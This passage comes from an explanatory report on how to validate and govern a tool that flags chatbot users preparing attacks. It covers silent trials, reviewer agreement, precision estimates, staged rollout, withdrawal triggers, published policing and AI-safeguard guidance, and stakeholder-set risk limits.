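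Planted cases have to be rare. If one account in ten is a planted threat, reviewers become more alert than they are on an ordinary day, and the test overstates how well they normally perform. Someone must also intercept each planted case before it reaches the police, who would otherwise search for a person who doesn't exist.

Real cases have no answer key, but two people can judge them independently. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 accounts. Both call 40 of them threats, each calls another 30 threats that the other dismisses, and both dismiss the remaining 900. They agree on 94% of accounts, which says little, because two reviewers who each picked 70 accounts at random would agree on 87%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the agreement expected by chance:

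kappa = (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.54, the reviewers agree on only 40 of the 100 accounts that at least one of them considered a threat. The company should clarify its criteria and retrain the reviewers before it uses their verdicts to judge software.

### A silent run with numbers

The example company's run lasts 13 weeks. The tool scores 200,000 accounts and stores the scores in a sealed log, while staff work as before. A separate team of investigators reads the tool's 1,000 highest-scoring accounts, the 1,000 that staff chose, and a random 2,000 from the rest. The accounts arrive shuffled, so the team can't tell how each one was chosen. Two investigators judge each account and look at it again after 30 days, and a third settles disagreements.

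The two lists share 300 accounts, so there are 3,700 to read. At 20 minutes per reading, the first round takes about 2,500 hours, which is three months of work for five people.

| Accounts read | Number | Confirmed threats | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% (4.7% to 7.6%) |
| Chosen by staff | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% (2.5% to 4.8%) |
| On both lists (counted in both rows above) | 300 | 25 | 8.3% (5.7% to 12%) |
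| Random sample of the rest | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% (0.001% to 0.28%) |

The two lists share 25 threats, so the fair comparison is between the 35 that only the tool found and the ten that only staff found. The tool found 25 more threats than staff did, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 38 (25 ± 1.96 × √45). The lower end is above the minimum gain of ten threats that the company set in advance.

The random sample gives a rough estimate of how many threats both methods missed. It contained one threat, which after weighting suggests about 99 among the 198,300 accounts on neither list. Adding the 70 threats already found gives about 169, of which the tool caught 60, or 36%. But one case is very weak evidence, and the tool's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%, so the company should not tell anyone what share of attackers the tool catches.

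Even so, the sample helps show how many cases the tool misses. Bristol's authorities used police-built models to find children at risk of exploitation, but nobody had drawn a sample to find out how many the models missed. Wilding and Burgess quote a worker who knew of exploited girls but said "they don't come up".

Precision is almost certainly above the written pass mark for a suspension (1%) and below the one for a police visit (9%). The company can therefore use the tool to choose which accounts investigators read, and can suspend an account temporarily while they look into it. A flag alone cannot justify a police visit, but investigators can still refer any of the 60 confirmed cases based on what they found. The company should also keep reviewing some accounts that staff pick themselves, since it would miss ten threats without them.

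West Midlands Police's ethics committee asked the developers of another model to report errors in plain counts, which people with no training in statistics can dispute. In that format, the company would report that its tool flagged 1,000 of 200,000 accounts, that 940 of the flagged users were not preparing an attack as far as investigators could tell, and that the tool missed about 110 users who were preparing one.

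### Release in stages

Los Angeles extended LASER to 15 more areas based on one good year in one area. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a slower path for medical models. The model is first tested on old data from the same hospital, then on old data from other hospitals. A locked version then makes forecasts that doctors don't see. Next, a small study examines how doctors use the model, followed by a randomised trial and permanent monitoring.

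The chatbot company could start with one team of investigators, who see the tool's flags but can only read the accounts. The company would track how often they overrule the tool and whether they begin to agree with it out of habit. After a quarter, it could allow temporary suspensions with a quick appeal and add other teams through a staggered rollout.

More serious responses to a forecast should always rest on what a person found. The developers of Most Serious Violence proposed such a rule, under which being on their high-risk list "would not be enough to justify" spending police resources on someone. At the National Academies workshop, Renée Cummings similarly argued that the risk of forecasts about places depends on the response, from little risk for better street lighting to a lot for unconstitutional searches.

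### Following up everyone flagged

For each flag, the company should record the date, the score, the model version, the reviewer's verdict, the response and what happened over the following months. It would have been impossible to compile such a record from LASER's database because of its missing dates.

The records must include people whom reviewers cleared. Some may turn out to be dangerous, which is how the company learns about wrong dismissals. Others will have lost an account they needed for work or been visited by police, and evaluators should count those harms when they measure the effects of false flags. Keeping a file on an innocent person is itself an intrusion, so evaluators should store these records under code numbers, away from the staff who make decisions, and delete them when the follow-up ends. A dismissed flag must never raise a person's later score, the way police stops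 did in LASER.

### Model changes and withdrawal

Avon and Somerset Police originally built its child exploitation models on data that included Bristol City Council's. According to Wilding and Burgess, the force then dropped the council's data to cover five council areas with one method. Council staff noticed that the results had become strange, and one wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. Outside reviewers who tried to test the models could not find the source code or the list of variables, and neither authority seems to have kept a record of why it stopped using the models.

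A change in the data, or in any software earlier in the chain, is therefore as good a reason to retest as a change in the code. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports a warning by British researchers that when police link AI systems in sequence, each can carry forward and compound the errors of the one before it.

Retesting can take less work than the first test. If the old and new versions run silently on the same accounts, and each raises 1,000 flags of which 900 match, investigators only have to read the 100 new flags and the 100 that disappeared. The company should keep the old version in use until investigators have read them.

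The organization using the tool should also write down beforehand what would make it switch the tool off, and give that decision to someone who did not buy or build the tool. Setting the threshold is hard because the number of confirmed threats varies by chance. With 1,000 flags a quarter, a tool with a steady precision of 6% will produce 60 confirmed threats on average, but fewer than 60 in about half of all quarters. An alarm set at fewer than 45 would go off by chance only about once in 50 quarters. It would almost always detect a fall in precision to 3%, but would detect a fall to 5% only about one time in five. Two poor quarters in a row could serve as a second, more sensitive alarm.

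Other conditions for suspending the tool need no statistics. The company should suspend it if nobody can reproduce an old score, if more than a few per cent of flags have no recorded outcome, if a response seriously harms someone whom investigators later clear, or if staff stop reading the flags. One Bristol worker used to check all 30 names on a list but "kind of stopped doing that" because it took so long.

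Few organisations seem to plan how they will monitor, adapt and retire their models. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how hospitals do this.

### When there are too few attacks

The example counts preparation because attacks are too rare to count. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, recommends a similar approach in silent trials, measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one doctors care about.

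The substitute limits what the company can claim. If one in ten people who prepare an attack would carry it out, a flagged user in the example has a 0.6% chance of becoming an attacker. Nobody knows the fraction, and the run cannot measure it. The company can truthfully say that its tool finds people who are making preparations, which is a good reason to read their accounts. It has no evidence that the tool forecasts attacks, and should not describe a flagged user to the police as a likely attacker.

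Some harms are so rare that even preparation for them is almost never found. A tool that looks for biological weapons plots might go years without a confirmed case. Evaluators can still measure how often it flags working biologists, and can use planted cases to test whether it catches the plots that experts have thought of. These results would support refusing a request or asking a specialist to read the conversation, but not ranking users by how dangerous they are.

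### Objections to testing first

A purely silent run leaves real threats unanswered. The tool in the example found 35 threats that staff had missed, and a company that left them alone for 13 weeks would struggle to justify that after a shooting. But investigators read those accounts anyway. When they find something urgent, they can record the evidence first, so that later action cannot erase the outcome, and then pass the case to ordinary staff without mentioning the score. The run is no longer perfectly silent for those users, but the loss is small. Doctors in the Toronto study likewise went on treating patients as usual.

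People may die while a tool is being validated. At the National Academies workshop, the former police chief Philip Lukens suggested weighing validation requirements against the urgency of a threat. That is reasonable, and the way to do it is to plan an early look at the results. After four weeks, the example run would have about 18 confirmed threats among 308 flags, which gives an interval of 3.7% to 9% for the share of flags that are confirmed threats. That is enough to permit suspensions, though the comparison with staff would still be uncertain. The company must choose the date of this look beforehand, because a team that checks every morning and stops on the first good day is likely to approve a tool that doesn't work.

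Publishing every result could help attackers, so the company can publish its totals and show the warning signs and any breakdown by type of plot only to an inspector. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, suggests in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers share their full case with outside reviewers and publish a version with sensitive parts removed. An overall sensitivity of 36% might encourage someone, but it would be a poor reason to attack, since the company could not rule out a true sensitivity of 83%.

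The best of the objections is that human judgment may be worse than the tool's, and nobody has tested that either. In Philadelphia an algorithm picked dangerous people better than officers or analysts did, and little valid evidence supported airport officers' practice of judging passengers by their behaviour. Testing only the software would leave bad hunches unchecked, so the silent run tests staff judgment too. If staff picks have a precision of 3.5%, a staff member's pick does not justify a police visit either. Beating staff is not enough for the tool to pass, because it could still be too inaccurate for the response the company has in mind.

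### What published guidance asks for

No standards body seems to have published a validation procedure specifically for threat forecasts. The closest guidance covers police tools, government AI and AI developers' safeguards against misuse.

| | College of Policing | OMB | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Police AI in England and Wales | High-impact AI in US federal agencies | Developers' safeguards against misuse |
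| Compare with | A person doing the same task, for generative AI | The agency's existing process | Requirements the developer states first |
| Live or adversarial test | A few users on live data, with no effect on the public | Testing that reflects real-world outcomes | Testers try to get past the safeguards |
| Independent check | Ethics body, then the chief constable | A reviewer in the agency who did not work on development | Third parties gather or assess the evidence |
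| After release | Lock each version and test the next | Monitor, and reassess after significant changes | Reassess regularly |

The College of Policing comes closest to requiring a silent run. It also advises forces not to use accuracy for rare events and to weigh how serious each error is, so that sending burglary leaflets to one postcode too many counts for less than missing someone at risk of death. But it does not ask for a comparison with existing methods when a tool makes forecasts. Its summary recommends precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) but explains both in terms of the cases a tool returned. A force that relied on the summary without reading the appendix it refers to could report good results and never count a missed case. For measuring benefits after these tests, the College's *Impact evaluation* recommends a randomised trial as the most robust method.

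The OMB memorandum presumes that forecasts of crime and risk assessments of individuals are high-impact, and an official who disagrees must say so in writing. It exempts small pilots from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, but an untested forecast can first do harm in a pilot that acts on real people. Agencies must stop using a system if they don't follow the required practices for it, but if they follow them and the system performs badly, the memorandum calls only for "appropriate mitigations". It exempts intelligence agencies but encourages them to follow the same practices.

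The AI Security Institute offers the clearest starting point. It tells developers to state what a safeguard must achieve, and against whom, before they collect evidence. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* includes an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This guidance is about blocking dangerous requests, so it would need to add a baseline and a false positive rate before it suited forecasts about people.

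None of the three sets a numerical pass mark. That is sensible for guidance covering so many uses, but it means an agency can follow all three and still approve a poor tool.

The supporting methods are also unfinished. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, with about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found no trusted standards to monitor against. One participant said that measuring uncertainty was "in fact, ignored". In Britain, PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a workshop with police chiefs and the Home Office on what forces need from practical guidance on evaluating language models.

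Even medicine has no formal guidance on silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that Melissa McCradden, who worked on the Toronto kidney model, now leads a project to write some and would like the trials to become mandatory.

### Who sets the limits

The pass mark depends on how many needless intrusions are acceptable for each threat found, and the people who run the tool should not decide that alone. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to include others. In Britain, 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics met for a day and, in mixed groups, rated 13 police uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk, paying particular attention to racial bias.

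All three groups that assessed crime hot-spot maps rated them medium risk, meaning police could use them in specific contexts with rigorous checks. Participants thought planning patrols was a legitimate goal but objected to relying on arrest data and to treating more arrests as success. All four groups that assessed tools for predicting whether a person will reoffend said police should not use them. They objected to the idea itself and doubted that a score would prevent anything. Some suggested asking what would help the person avoid reoffending, such as housing or work.

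Across the 13 uses, participants kept returning to whether the tool worked at all, and they also wanted to know how well people do the same job without it. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an earlier study of a crime-mapping tool in which community members were more likely than experts to question why anyone wanted it. That is a good reason to invite community members before the company buys the software.

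Forecasts about chatbot users look more like reoffending scores than like maps. But the groups did not consider forecasts of attacks, where the stakes are higher, and might have judged those differently. The groups were also not a sample of the public. Most of the community representatives already worked with the police on racial equality, so the groups lacked people who refuse to. Most British officers do not carry guns, which makes a mistaken visit less dangerous than in the United States. Jorgensen and colleagues say that any police force citing their work to support a technology would be misusing the work.

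Their method would suit a threat-forecasting tool better than their ratings would. A company could hold such a day while its written plan is still a draft, and ask the groups about its own trade-off. In the example, investigators read the accounts of about 16 harmless people for every threat they find. Participants could say whether they would accept that ratio for reading an account, for suspending it and for sending police to visit its owner. Accepting it for suspension would set the threshold for suspension at one in 17, or about 6%, well above the 1% that the company had assumed. The tool's precision of 6% would then no longer clearly pass, and the company would have to raise the score at which it flags an account or use the tool only to choose what investigators read.
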